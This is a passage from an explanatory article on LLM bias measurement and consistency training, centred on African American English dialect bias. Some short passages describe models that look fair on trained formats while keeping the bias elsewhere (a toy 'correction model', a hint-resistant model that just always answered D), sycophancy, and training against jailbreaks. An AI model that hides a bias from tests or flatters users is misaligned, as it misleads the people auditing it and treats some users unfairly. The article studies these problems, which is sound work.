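A score of 0.5 means no preference, and a higher score means the model leans towards the stereotype. Kumar used 362 English items, mostly from two established stereotype test sets, StereoSet and BBQ, and used software to translate them into seven other languages.

The average English score was 0.536, and the average was lower in all 70 combinations of a model and another language. Hindi had the largest drop, 0.030, so an auditor might well conclude that the models are fairer in Hindi.

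Kumar reworded the English items, mainly by translating them into German, Finnish or Japanese and back, to measure how much scores move when the language stays the same. This moved a model's average by about 0.008, which Kumar used as a *noise floor* for judging the other changes. Of the 70 drops, 28 remained statistically reliable after correcting for the number of tests, while none of the 30 comparisons with reworded English did. The 70 results are not independent, because all the models were tested on the same translations. When Kumar averaged over models and tested item by item, scores in Hindi, Korean and Swahili fell clearly further than scores on reworded English, but Spanish scores did not.

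A test can also miss a gap because it is too small. Kumar added artificial shifts to the reworded English scores and checked how often the procedure detected them. With about 360 items, it detected a shift of 0.06 in 94% of runs but a shift of 0.02 in only 19%.

Some of the drops were real, but this did not show that bias had fallen. If the models held weaker versions of the same stereotypes in Hindi or Swahili, items with high scores in English should still score relatively high in translation, and scores should be closer to 0.5. But the correlation between an item's English score and its translated score was only 0.23, compared with 0.48 for reworded English. Restricting the comparison to faithful translations raised it only to 0.27. In most languages, scores were also about as far from 0.5 as in English. The average distance was 0.12 in English and between 0.11 and 0.16 in the other languages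 except Hindi, where it was 0.08. Kumar attributes Hindi's figure to longer continuations, which dilute the effect of a single word.

The smartphone item shows how this happens. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 0.93 on it in English, 0.72 in Spanish and 0.41 in Swahili. Aya-23-8B scored 0.83 in English, 0.88 in Chinese and 0.32 in Spanish. Over hundreds of items, opposite preferences partly cancel, so the average moves towards 0.5 even though the individual preferences remain strong. Of the scores that leaned towards the stereotype in English, 23% reversed after translation and 32% became roughly neutral.

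To check whether the translated scores were unreliable, Kumar had another model reword some of the Hindi and Spanish items within the same language. The scores before and after correlated at 0.84 in Hindi and 0.82 in Spanish. This was a fairly easy test to pass, because the rewordings stayed close to the originals and kept the words that distinguished the two continuations. Still, the result suggests the scores are unlikely to be pure noise. It remains unclear whether the models' stereotypes differ between languages or whether translation changed what the items express. On the stereotypes as the English items define them, the models leaned less in other languages, but the average doesn't show whether they are less biased towards people who use those languages.

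Even a simple labelling mistake can give false reassurance. When Kumar put back into the analysis two common errors that each score some items in the wrong direction, the English average fell to 0.490 and none of the 70 drops was reliable.

A tester could estimate how much rewording alone changes ratings by writing a second Standard American English version of each tweet and measuring the rating gap between the two Standard American English versions. If the gap between African American English and Standard American English is no larger than this noise floor, it is poor evidence of dialect bias. A significance test against zero doesn't show whether the dialect gap is larger than the gap from rewording.

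### From scores to selection

An employer with three interview slots acts on the order of the candidates, and the average score of a group may say little about who comes first. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, tested whether common bias measures predict who is chosen when only the top $k$ candidates succeed. They defined the allocation gap between groups A and B as

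$$\Delta = \phi(A,k) - \phi(B,k)$$

where $\phi$ is the share of a group's candidates who are selected.

Two groups can have the same average rating and still have a very large allocation gap. Suppose that nine of the ten candidates in group A score 0.91 and the tenth scores 0.81, while all ten in group B score 0.90. Both groups average 0.90. If the employer takes the top nine candidates, all nine come from group A because they score 0.01 higher, a difference too small to matter in a rating. The allocation gap is then 0.9.

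The researchers ran ten models on two tasks. In the first, each model judged whether job candidates suited a position, and the names on the resumes indicated gender and race. In the second, it scored essays by native English speakers and by learners from ten Asian countries and territories from 1 to 5. The researchers ranked candidates by expected score and simulated the selection many times.

For essays, the difference in average scores predicted the allocation gap well, with a correlation of 0.89. For resumes, the correlation was only 0.13, and it stayed below 0.2 as the number of places rose from one to five. When the researchers used average scores to rank the models by fairness on resumes, models with larger allocation gaps often ranked as fairer. They suggest that the contrast between essays and resumes comes from how the scores were distributed. Essay scores were fairly symmetrical,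 while resume scores bunched near the top with a few extremely low values. Those low values can change an average without affecting who gets selected.

Cyberey and colleagues recommend the rank-biserial correlation instead. It compares every candidate in group A with every candidate in group B. The measure is $f - u$, where $f$ is the share of comparisons that A's candidate wins and $u$ is the share that B's candidate wins. In the example above, it is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. It correlated with the allocation gap at 0.86 for resumes and 0.94 for essays, partly because the measure and the selection both depend on the order of the candidates. That shared dependence is also the reason to use it when a model's scores will be used to make a shortlist. The models in the study were mostly small and are now old, and none of the groups differed by dialect.

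Ratings and rankings can also show different gaps in newer models. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, requests for financial help from people whose names suggested their race. When the models rated the urgency of one request at a time from 1 to 5, they scored Asian claimants 0.05 points higher than White claimants, and Black claimants 0.09 points higher than White claimants. When they ranked several requests side by side, they put Asian claimants 0.067 places below White claimants, and Black claimants about level with White claimants. These effects are small, but for Asian claimants the gap in ratings was in the opposite direction to the gap in rankings. Because the models always rated requests one at a time and ranked them side by side, it is hard to tell whether the change of task or the presence of other claimants caused the difference.

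Lukk also had the models divide $10,000 among the claimants. When the requests differed only in names that signalled race, the median model split the money equally every time. When the requests also described different situations, which made the racial comparison less obvious, it split the money equally in only 2% of cases. The average gap between White claimants and other groups rose from $36 to $121. Some of that rise may be noise, because the amounts vary more when the situations differ, and random variation increases the average absolute difference. Lukk suggests that models may recognize an obvious bias test, or may have learned from similar tests in training. Equal shares are also a reasonable answer to identical requests, but that would not explain a gap that appears when the comparison is less obvious.

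An obvious comparison does not seem to protect AAE speakers in the same way. Kondapally and colleagues found that most dialect gaps widened when two tweets with the same meaning appeared together in one prompt, even though this test is about as obvious as Lukk's identical requests.

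## How training for equal scores works, and what it leaves undetermined

If a tester can calculate a gap from a model's outputs, a developer can usually train the model to shrink it. The developer adds a penalty for the gap to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, and training adjusts the weights until the penalty falls. This method comes from a definition of fairness that required more than equal outputs.

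### From a causal definition to an output penalty

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, called a prediction fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. They made this precise with a causal model, a set of equations for which facts about a person cause which others. Take a person in group $a$ with other observed facts $x$, and let $\hat{Y}_g$ be the prediction that this person would get as a member of group $g$. The prediction is counterfactually fair if every other group $g$ gives each outcome $y$ the same probability as the person's own group:

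$$\Pr(\hat{Y}_g = y \mid x, a) = \Pr(\hat{Y}_a = y \mid x, a)$$

To calculate the left-hand side, we use the observed facts to infer background factors that none of those facts cause. We then change the group to $g$ and recalculate everything the group affects, including the prediction.

One example is a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. People of a certain race prefer red cars too, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. If the insurer charges more for red cars, it overcharges people of that race, even though its formula doesn't include race. A tester who changed the race on an application form and left the car red would find no difference in price. Under the causal definition, the price does differ, because changing the driver's race also changes how likely the car is to be red.

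Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, brought the idea to text by doing roughly what that tester does. Their baseline classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. They swapped one identity word for another, left the rest of the text alone, and required the two outputs to differ by no more than a small tolerance. To train for this, they added a penalty to the ordinary loss $J$:

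$$\sum_{x} J(f(x), y) + \lambda \sum_{x} \mathbb{E}_{x'} \left| g(x) - g(x') \right|$$

Here $f(x)$ is the predicted probability of toxicity, $g(x)$ is the corresponding logit, $x'$ is a randomly chosen edited copy of the text, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to equality relative to accuracy. With $\lambda = 5$, the average gap on non-toxic comments fell from 0.140 to 0.002 for the identity words used in training. Both example sentences scored 14%, and overall accuracy barely changed.

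The penalty was practical because it needed no explicit causal model, and nobody has a trustworthy set of equations for how a person's background shapes what they write. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), a follow-up to the original definition, says that applying the definition requires a causal model. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) stresses that the model must be well founded, since a prediction can be fair under a wrong model but unfair in reality.

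But the penalty also had a drawback, because a word swap leaves in place everything else associated with the group, such as names, places and topics, and a classifier can still use those. Dialect pairs are better in this respect because a translator rewrites the whole sentence. The content still stays the same, though, and a person who had grown up speaking another dialect might have written about other things.

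Kusner and colleagues also proved that a prediction is fair under the original definition if it uses only facts that group membership does not influence. This holds for every person the causal model covers. An output penalty has no such guarantee. It makes outputs similar on the pairs in the training data, but whether they are similar on other inputs depends on what the model learned. Neither approach directly restricts what a model represents internally, since both definitions concern the prediction.

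### Four training targets

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, use a general formula for training a model to treat two versions of an input alike. In simplified form it is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\, d\big(f(x), f(x')\big) \right]$$

where $f$ is whatever the developer reads off the model and $d$ is a measure of difference. For ratings of matched pairs, there are four main choices. Let $p_k$ be the probability of digit $k$ for the Standard American English text and $p'_k$ its probability for the AAE text.

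The simplest choice is to give both texts the same label $y$, a single digit:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} = -\log p_y - \log p'_y$$

Kondapally and colleagues trained on labels of this kind, using the model's own score for the Standard American English tweet as the label. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) describes a similar method, in which the model's answer to an unaltered prompt becomes the required answer to altered versions of that prompt.

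This loss raises the probability of the chosen digit for each text separately, without comparing the two texts. For the earlier applicants' texts, A and B, the most likely score was 3 in both cases, but the expected scores were 3.33 and 2.51. With a label of 3, the loss is 0.69 for each text, so it doesn't reflect this difference. If training continued until the probability of a 3 reached 1, the two distributions would be identical. If it stops at 0.9, the remaining 0.1 could be on 4 for A and on 2 for B, giving expected scores of 3.1 and 2.9.

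A squared penalty on expected scores does compare the texts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mean}} = \Big(\sum_k k\,p_k - \sum_k k\,p'_k\Big)^2$$

For A and B, the squared difference between average scores is 0.82², or 0.67. Each average uses the probabilities of all five digits but doesn't show how the scores are spread. Always scoring 3 and scoring 1 or 5 with equal probability therefore count as equal, although only the second can reach a shortlist that requires at least a 4.

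A divergence between the full distributions closes that loophole. A common choice is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each distribution lies from the average of the two, $m_k = (p_k + p'_k)/2$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{JS}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{m_k} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k p'_k \log\frac{p'_k}{m_k}$$

It is about 0.14 for A and B. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 0.69, when they do not overlap. If two distributions produce the same digit but differ in their probabilities, it is above 0.

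The last option is to penalize differences between activations. If $h_{l,t}$ and $h'_{l,t}$ are the activations for the two texts at layer $l$ and token position $t$, the penalty averages over $n$ such places:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{l,t} \left\lVert h_{l,t} - h'_{l,t} \right\rVert^2$$

| Target | Information it uses | Value for A and B | What it can leave in place |
|---|---|---|---|
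| Same label | Probability of one digit for each text | 0.69 for each text | Different leftover probabilities, if training stops early |
| Squared gap | The two expected scores | 0.67 | Differences in the spread of scores |
| Divergence | All the digit probabilities | 0.14 | Any internal difference that does not change the digits |
| Activation penalty | Activations at chosen layers and positions | Depends on the activations | Differences at other layers or positions, or in other prompts |

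The label's one advantage over the other three is that it sets the value both scores should reach. A squared gap or a divergence is just as small if the model lowers text A's score to match text B's, so a developer has to combine either one with something that keeps the scores accurate.

Even a divergence of zero barely constrains the activations. The relative probabilities of the five digits depend on only four differences between logits, so two final-layer activations in LLaMA-3.1-8B, each made of 4,096 numbers, can produce the same relative probabilities and still differ in thousands of independent ways. Activations in earlier layers are constrained even less.

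*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared methods related to the squared gap and the divergence on freely written answers. The models were trained with reinforcement learning. A second model, called the reward model, grades each answer, and training makes highly graded answers more likely. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in race or gender. Ordinary training of this kind improved the answers but made them depend more on the race or gender in the prompt.

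One remedy used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to match the probabilities of every next token under the two prompts. The resulting model did well when choosing from fixed options but much worse on open-ended answers, which began alike under the two prompts and then diverged. Another remedy penalized the squared gap between the average rewards for the two prompts. But a reward model, like human judges with shifting standards, can grade the same answer differently depending on the group named in the prompt. So the researchers also tried swapping the group words in the answers and grading both sets under one prompt. A panel of three other models rated that version's open-ended answers highest.

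When the output is a one-digit rating, the full distribution over digits captures everything about that output, so matching it is the strictest output target. But Demir and colleagues found that the target that compared more detail transferred less well to free text, which is a reason not to rely on that strictness elsewhere. Their experiment used a small model and named the groups openly, so the results could differ when dialect signals the group. None of their methods restored the even treatment the model had shown before reinforcement learning.

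### Penalizing internal differences

If equal outputs don't determine what happens inside the model, the natural next step is to train the internals directly. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tried two ways of doing this in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*. They had found that GPT-2 continued "My friend is a baker, and we..." more positively than the same sentence about an accountant. They trained two models of similar size, penalizing differences in how each model internally represented a text and a copy with the occupation, country or name changed.

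Their embedding penalty made the activations themselves similar. If $\bar{h}$ and $\bar{h}'$ are the averages of the last two layers' activations for the two texts, it is

$$1 - \frac{\bar{h} \cdot \bar{h}'}{\lVert \bar{h} \rVert \, \lVert \bar{h}' \rVert}$$

The sentiment penalty passed the activations through a small classifier trained to predict sentiment, then compared the classifier's outputs. The activations for a baker and an accountant could therefore still differ in every respect except how positive the text was likely to be.

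Both penalties reduced the bias but also made the text less relevant to the prompt. Without a penalty, 9.9% of continuations from the model trained on news mentioned the occupation in the prompt. That fell to 1.8% under the strongest embedding penalty and 2.4% under the strongest sentiment penalty, so in both cases the model had largely learned to ignore the occupation. At similar levels of fairness, though, the sentiment penalty generally kept the text more relevant to the prompt.

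The same choice arises with dialect. *TADA* (2023) adapted models to English dialects with an explicit alignment loss, which is closer to the embedding penalty. If a careless translator has turned "he be working" into "he is working", this kind of penalty trains the model to lose the habitual meaning. A penalty modelled on the sentiment version would equalize only an internal estimate of, say, competence. It would need a classifier that captures the model's judgement of competence, and it would not cover any part of that judgement that the classifier missed.

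Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared output and internal targets on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. They trained models to respond to a question with a misleading hint as they would to the same question without the hint. One method trained on the output tokens, and the other penalized the squared distance between activations over the text that the two prompts share at the end. In a rating prompt that puts the tweet first, that shared text would be the instructions after the tweet.

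The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally well. In Gemma 3 4B, however, the distance between activations on the hinted and unhinted prompts rose during output training. So a model's answers can become more alike while its activations move apart. This is the most direct evidence here that output training leaves internal states undetermined, but a larger distance does not necessarily mean a larger bias, because activations can differ in many ways that do not affect the answer.

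Training on outputs can work better than training on internal targets. Gautam and colleagues also tested Gemma models that produce distressed-sounding replies when a user keeps rejecting their work. Training on outputs almost eliminated these replies, while all three methods with internal targets made them more common.

### Three models with equal scores

A toy model makes the problem easier to see. Suppose that a model's internal judgement of a text is a single number,

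$$h = q - 0.8a$$

where $q$ is the quality of the text on the 1-to-5 scale, and $a$ is 1 for AAE and 0 for Standard American English. Before training, the model reports $h$ as its score, so AAE costs a writer 0.8 points. A developer then trains the model to give equal scores to matched pairs, one text per prompt. At least three different models would satisfy the developer.

The *removal model* no longer subtracts anything, so $h = q$. The *correction model* still computes $h = q - 0.8a$, but adds $0.8a$ back whenever the prompt asks for an isolated rating. The *constant model* answers 3 to everything. For a matched pair of quality 4, they give these scores:

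| Model | Isolated: Standard American English | Isolated: AAE | Side by side: Standard American English | Side by side: AAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Removal | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Correction | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Constant | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

All three models give both texts in each pair the same score when they rate them in isolation. The correction model still shows the full gap when it compares the texts side by side. It also uses dialect in a second way, because it has to detect AAE to add the 0.8 back. The constant model is fair but useless, because it gives good and bad texts the same score.

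A squared gap or a divergence, applied to isolated ratings, is zero for all three models. Labels rule out the constant model if they vary enough. But models' scores tend to cluster, and if 70% of the labels are 3, a model that always answers 3 is right 70% of the time. A squared penalty on $h$ is 0.8², or 0.64, for the correction model. But if the developer applies that penalty only to isolated ratings, the model could compute $h = q$ for those and still compute $h = q - 0.8a$ when it sees two texts together. The penalty would also be zero for a model whose $h$ was the same number for every text.

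Something like the constant model has appeared in practice. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained models to ignore hints in multiple-choice questions. After training with one method, Gemma-2-2B answered D to 54% of questions that contained no hint. This made the method seem unusually successful, because a model with a strong preference for D will seem to resist any hint towards A, B or C. Under a stricter count that allowed for this, the method removed only 18% of hint-following when the hint came just after the answer options, and 10% when it came at the very end.

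### What rounding does to a leftover gap

Training rarely brings a gap to exactly zero. Suppose it shrinks the toy model's penalty on AAE from 0.8 to 0.3, and the model rounds its judgement to the nearest whole number. For a pair of texts of quality 3.0, the judgements are 3.0 and 2.7, so both texts get a 3. For a pair of quality 3.6, they are 3.6 and 3.3, so the Standard American English text gets a 4 and the AAE text gets a 3. The internal gap is the same in both pairs, but it lowers the AAE text's score only in the second, by a whole point. If the employer interviews only writers with a 4 or more, the writer of that text also misses out on an interview.

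If text quality is spread evenly along the scale, about 30% of pairs fall on either side of a rounding boundary, and the average gap in scores is still 0.3. An average over many varied pairs would therefore reveal the problem. But if every text in the test set has a quality between 2.9 and 3.4, both members of every pair get a 3, and the tester sees parity. The gap would reappear once someone used the model on stronger applicants.

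### Underspecification

The developer can't tell from the isolated scores which of the three toy models training has produced. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could return many different models that perform about equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. These models can behave very differently on other data, and which one the developer gets depends on arbitrary details of the training run.

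They demonstrated this by training the language model BERT five times from scratch and fine-tuning each copy twenty times, changing only the random seed. One of the tasks was to score how similar two sentences are. All 100 models did this about equally well, and their scores had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human scores. The researchers then tested whether the models scored "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these differences and the real share of women in each profession was 0.7 in some models but only 0.3 in others. A model's accuracy was a poor predictor of how strongly it relied on gender.

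The study examined gender associations in BERT, which is tiny by current standards, so its figures do not apply to dialect bias in larger models. The reasoning still applies, because a larger model has more weights and so at least as many ways to produce the same scores. Models in the study could be accurate without strong gender associations, so a model that lost its dialect bias would not have to be less accurate.

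The experiment also suggests an inexpensive way to check whether equal-score training determines how a model treats dialect. A developer could repeat the training with several random seeds and test how each resulting model rates texts side by side as well as in isolation. If the isolated gaps closed every time but the side-by-side gaps varied widely, the training would not have determined the model's treatment of dialect.

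### Whether varied training formats are enough

One objection is that the developer in the toy example trained on too narrow a set of prompts. Adding side-by-side ratings to the training data would rule out the correction model, since its squared gap there is 0.64. Adding rankings, yes-or-no questions and other scales would rule out similar models. A model would need a separate correction for each format, whereas removing the 0.8 is a single change that works everywhere. With enough variety in the prompts, removal might become the easiest solution to learn.

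This is a good argument, and Garg and colleagues' results lend it some support. Training on outputs can evidently change more of a model than its last step. They penalized only the classifier's outputs, but its internal vectors for different identity words also changed. The average cosine similarity between those vectors, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way, was 0.87, compared with 0.25 in the baseline. When they applied the penalty to non-toxic comments alone, the gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029.

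The same experiment shows where the argument can fail. The researchers trained the classifier on 35 identity words and held others out for testing. On the held-out words, the gap fell only from 0.091 to 0.076, so the classifier had not learned to ignore identity words in general.

Gupta and colleagues tested the effect of variety in training more directly. When they trained with the misleading hint always before the question, training removed most of the hint's influence in that position. When they moved the hint to the end of the prompt, the two methods with internal targets removed less than a tenth of its influence. The correction model behaves similarly. The researchers then repeated the output-based training with hints in four positions. This training also worked for hints at the end of the prompt, but on Llama-3.1-8B it became only half as effective for hints at the beginning. After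 training with hints always in one place, the attention heads that had carried the hints' influence before training still carried most of the influence that remained.

Varied training can succeed only if the data includes tasks that involve no ratings. Otherwise, a model could learn to add 0.8 back whenever a prompt asks for a number. This correction would work on every rating scale, whether items are rated alone or side by side, but it would fail when a recruiter asked the model to write a recommendation. Training must also be able to reach a general solution more easily than a collection of special cases. This is uncertain because fine-tuning starts from a model that already links dialect to competence.

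The developer also has to know when equal treatment is right. Garg and colleagues point out that "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" is not, so a good classifier should score them differently. Of 83 toxic comments that the baseline caught but their trained classifier missed, 27 were of this kind. In Gupta and colleagues' study, hints that pointed to the correct answer lost about as much influence as hints that pointed to a wrong one. To handle this problem, Demir and colleagues labelled each pair by whether the group should affect the answer, and penalized differences only where it should not. With dialect, a model should give both texts in a matched pair the same competence rating, but it should still tell them apart when asked which is in AAE.

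A developer who trains on every available format has none left for testing. The developer has to keep some formats out of the training data, and these should differ from the trained ones in more than scale or wording.

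## What equal-score training did to dialect bias in a 2026 experiment

Kondapally and colleagues trained a model to give matched tweets equal scores when it rated one tweet at a time. They then tested it on a format they had kept out of the training data, in which it rated both tweets of a pair in one prompt. In these side-by-side ratings, the dialect gap narrowed for four traits and widened for eight. Superficial parity could explain this result, but so could weak training or noise.

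### How the team collected the ratings

The 2,019 pairs come from a dataset that Sophie Groenwold and colleagues published in 2020. They selected tweets that a demographic model attributed to AAE speakers with 99.9% confidence, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rewrite them in Standard American English. Because the Standard American English versions are paid rewrites, they may be tidier than the original tweets for reasons unrelated to dialect.

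The twelve traits form six opposed pairs: intelligence and stupidity, determination and laziness, calmness and aggression, sophistication and unsophistication, politeness and rudeness, and articulation and incoherence. Some come from the Princeton Trilogy, and others reflect later research, such as the finding that clinicians unfamiliar with AAE sometimes mistake it for a speech disorder. The models were LLaMA-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and one that the paper calls GPT-4.0-mini.

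Each model rated the tweets under four conditions, seeing either one tweet or both, with the dialect either named or left out of the prompt. Besides adding a second tweet, the side-by-side prompt asked for twelve scores for "Person 1" and then twelve for "Person 2", whereas the isolated prompt mentioned no person. The model wrote the second set of scores with the first set already in its input, so it could judge the second tweet against the first. When the side-by-side prompt named the dialects, the Standard American English tweet always came first, and the paper reports no test with the order reversed.

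### The gaps before training

In isolated ratings, all three models favoured Standard American English on every trait. The difference was statistically significant in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and trait, all except LLaMA-3.1-8B on determination. Many of the gaps were modest, and LLaMA's d was below 0.5 for nine of the twelve traits.

Most gaps in the side-by-side ratings grew. DeepSeek-V3's d rose by 51.78% on average and passed 0.5 for every trait except determination. The table below shows the gaps in points, with the average side-by-side score for Standard American English first in each cell and the score for AAE second.

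| Trait | LLaMA-3.1-8B | GPT-4.0-mini | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 3.01 / 2.61 | 3.13 / 2.82 | 2.89 / 2.30 |
| Determination | 3.01 / 2.79 | 3.48 / 3.20 | 3.03 / 3.00 |
| Articulation | 3.84 / 3.03 | 3.51 / 2.87 | 3.31 / 1.83 |
| Incoherence | 1.93 / 3.14 | 2.80 / 2.22 | 1.84 / 3.24 |
| Unsophistication | 2.03 / 3.29 | 2.57 / 3.23 | 2.70 / 4.11 |

DeepSeek-V3 rated the AAE tweets almost 1.5 points lower for articulation on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4.0-mini's incoherence scores favour AAE, although the paper's text describes this model as favouring Standard American English on undesirable traits too. This discrepancy may be a misprint. The same set of averages includes a GPT-4.0-mini aggression score of 1.20 with a standard deviation of 1.08, which is impossible because scores on this scale with that average cannot have a standard deviation above 0.87.

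Side-by-side comparison did not widen the gap in every model. Two other LLaMA versions had smaller side-by-side gaps than LLaMA-3.1-8B, and a somewhat garbled caption suggests that comparison did not consistently widen their gaps when the prompt left out the dialect. Naming the dialect also had mixed effects. It lowered d for LLaMA-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V3 in isolated ratings, but raised d for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.0-mini in side-by-side ratings. Kondapally and colleagues write in their discussion that naming the dialect intensified bias across all models and traits, but their isolated results contradict this.

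The fixed order is also a problem for the labelled comparisons. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, had three models choose between résumés of similar quality and found that position mattered more than the candidate's gender. When GPT-4o-mini compared a man with a woman, it picked the candidate in the favoured position 92.8% of the time. That position was the first for strong résumés and a later one for weak résumés. Order may affect scores less than it affects choices, and it could not alone explain gaps that also appear in isolated ratings. But it could account for part of the increase, and only a test with both orders would show how much.

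Newer models also show dialect bias when they judge texts one at a time. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.2 and Phi-4 Mini fifteen matched pairs of texts in African American English (AAE) and Standard American English. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the largest gap. Choosing adjectives from a short list, it called the writer "lazy" for ten of the AAE texts and three of the Standard American English ones. When it had to choose between janitor and software engineer, it chose janitor for 14 of the 15 AAE writers and 8 of the 15 others. Fifteen pairs is a very small sample, and a few are poor matches. For example, one of the "standard" sentences contains "ain't". The study did not test side-by-side rating, and no published study appears to have repeated that part of the experiment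 on newer models.

### Why comparison may widen a gap

*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation. A model that rates one text can judge it only against the scoring criteria. When it sees two texts, any difference between them stands out, even an irrelevant one. The paper's example is an interviewer who picks Alice over Bob for a research job because she speaks more fluently, although Bob may have stronger technical skills.

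To test the idea, the researchers used 319 pairs of answers in which the worse answer looked good but did not follow the instruction. GPT-4o-mini identified the better answer in 78% of pairs when it scored the answers separately and in 68% when it compared them directly. GPT-3.5 dropped from 52% to 36%, which is worse than guessing. The researchers then read the model's explanations for 100 wrong choices. In 64 of them, the model had correctly described the chosen answer's flaw before choosing it.

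Direct comparison raised agreement with human judges on ordinary answers from 62% to 67% for GPT-4o-mini and from 52% to 69% for GPT-4o. So comparison seems to make models more sensitive to differences in general, relevant or not. Matched tweets have the same meaning and differ in little except dialect and spelling. Jeong and colleagues studied features such as length and tone, so applying their work to dialect is a reasonable inference, but Kondapally and colleagues cite it as showing that comparison exaggerates differences between social identities.

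Models also rarely declare a tie when they compare two answers directly. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave four models pairs of answers that followed the instructions equally well. When the models scored the answers separately, they gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of cases. In direct comparisons they declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, although the prompt offered that option. In another test, the researchers took the answer a model had preferred less and made it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The model then switched its preference in about 35% of direct comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when it scored the answers separately.

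The side-by-side prompt did not ask for a winner, so DeepSeek-V3 could have given both tweets the same twelve scores. A tendency to avoid ties therefore cannot fully explain the dialect result, and the model's wider gaps are more worrying than they would be if the prompt had forced a choice.

### Equal résumé scores and unequal choices

Hiring studies show a similar difference between formats. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models job descriptions from 70 professions. Each description came with two CVs, one under a woman's name and one under a man's. Each pair appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time, so neither sex could benefit from having the better CV. The models chose the woman in 56.9% of cases, and the preference was statistically significant in all 22.

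When the same models scored the CVs one at a time from 1 to 10, women scored only slightly higher (d = 0.09), and the difference was not significant in any single model. An auditor looking only at those scores would probably have passed every model. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and split the sexes evenly between the two labels, the preference for women disappeared. Position mattered here too, with the models picking the first candidate 63.5% of the time, but the swapped names kept this from favouring either sex.

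The choices may reflect a preference that was already present in the scores, since the two CVs in each pair were similar in quality and even a tiny difference can decide between them. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* suggests the same.

 In that 2024 study, GPT-4 made fewer biased decisions when the task involved no comparison between candidates, though it still made some.

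However, comparing people does not always produce a gap. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, Rozado (2026) had 20 models choose between two people in 24 scenarios. The models chose women 56.4% of the time when the outcome was favourable, such as a promotion. When it was unfavourable, such as a layoff, they chose men and women about equally often. Ethnicity made almost no difference in either case.

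Isolated judgements do not always come out equal either. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, one version at a time, acting as either a recruiter or a senior expert. The male version got the higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Part of the gap came from wording the researchers had added, such as "empathetic" for women and "decisive" for men. Even so, isolated ratings on a 1-to-10 scale slightly favoured women, while the dollar estimates favoured men. The unit of the answer can evidently matter as much as the presence of a rival candidate.

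### Training one model towards equal scores

Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned only one model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, using LoRA. They labeled both tweets in each pair with the score the model had given the Standard American English tweet when rating it on its own.

The researchers chose Standard American English as the reference because the untrained models rated those tweets less negatively. They concede in their limitations section that this treats one dialect as the reference point, but say they meant to close the gap, not set a norm. However, a gap between two scores doesn't show which one is wrong. If the model gives a tweet extra credit for sounding educated, the Standard American English score is too high, and the training teaches the model to inflate the AAE score too. The average of the two scores would be a more neutral label. Human ratings are another option, though raters can also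 be prejudiced about dialect. The researchers add, citing scholars of language and race, that similar scores alone cannot define fair outcomes for AAE speakers, and that developers should also ask whether a model still treats Black language as inferior.

The labels were also noisy because LLaMA-3.1-8B was the least consistent of the three models. Another five runs would often have produced a different majority score.

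The training was light. It used 1,376 pairs, with 172 for validation and 173 for testing. These add up to 1,721 pairs, not 2,019, and the paper does not explain the difference. Perhaps the model refused to rate the remaining tweets, leaving them without labels. Training took an hour and made at most four passes through the data, at a learning rate of 0.00002, which is low for LoRA. The team tried 34 configurations and kept the one with the best validation loss. That loss measures how well the model reproduces the labels, which is not quite the same as how equally it scores the two dialects.

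### Conflicting lists of improved traits

The paper describes the side-by-side results in one way but the isolated results in several. The abstract mentions improvement on "some stereotypical traits" without naming them. The table below lists the other descriptions of the isolated results, with a dash where a passage does not mention the trait. The opening figure's caption does not specify a format, but the training it describes used isolated ratings.

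| Trait | Opening caption | Contribution list | Results section, isolated | Results section, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | – | narrower | wider | wider |
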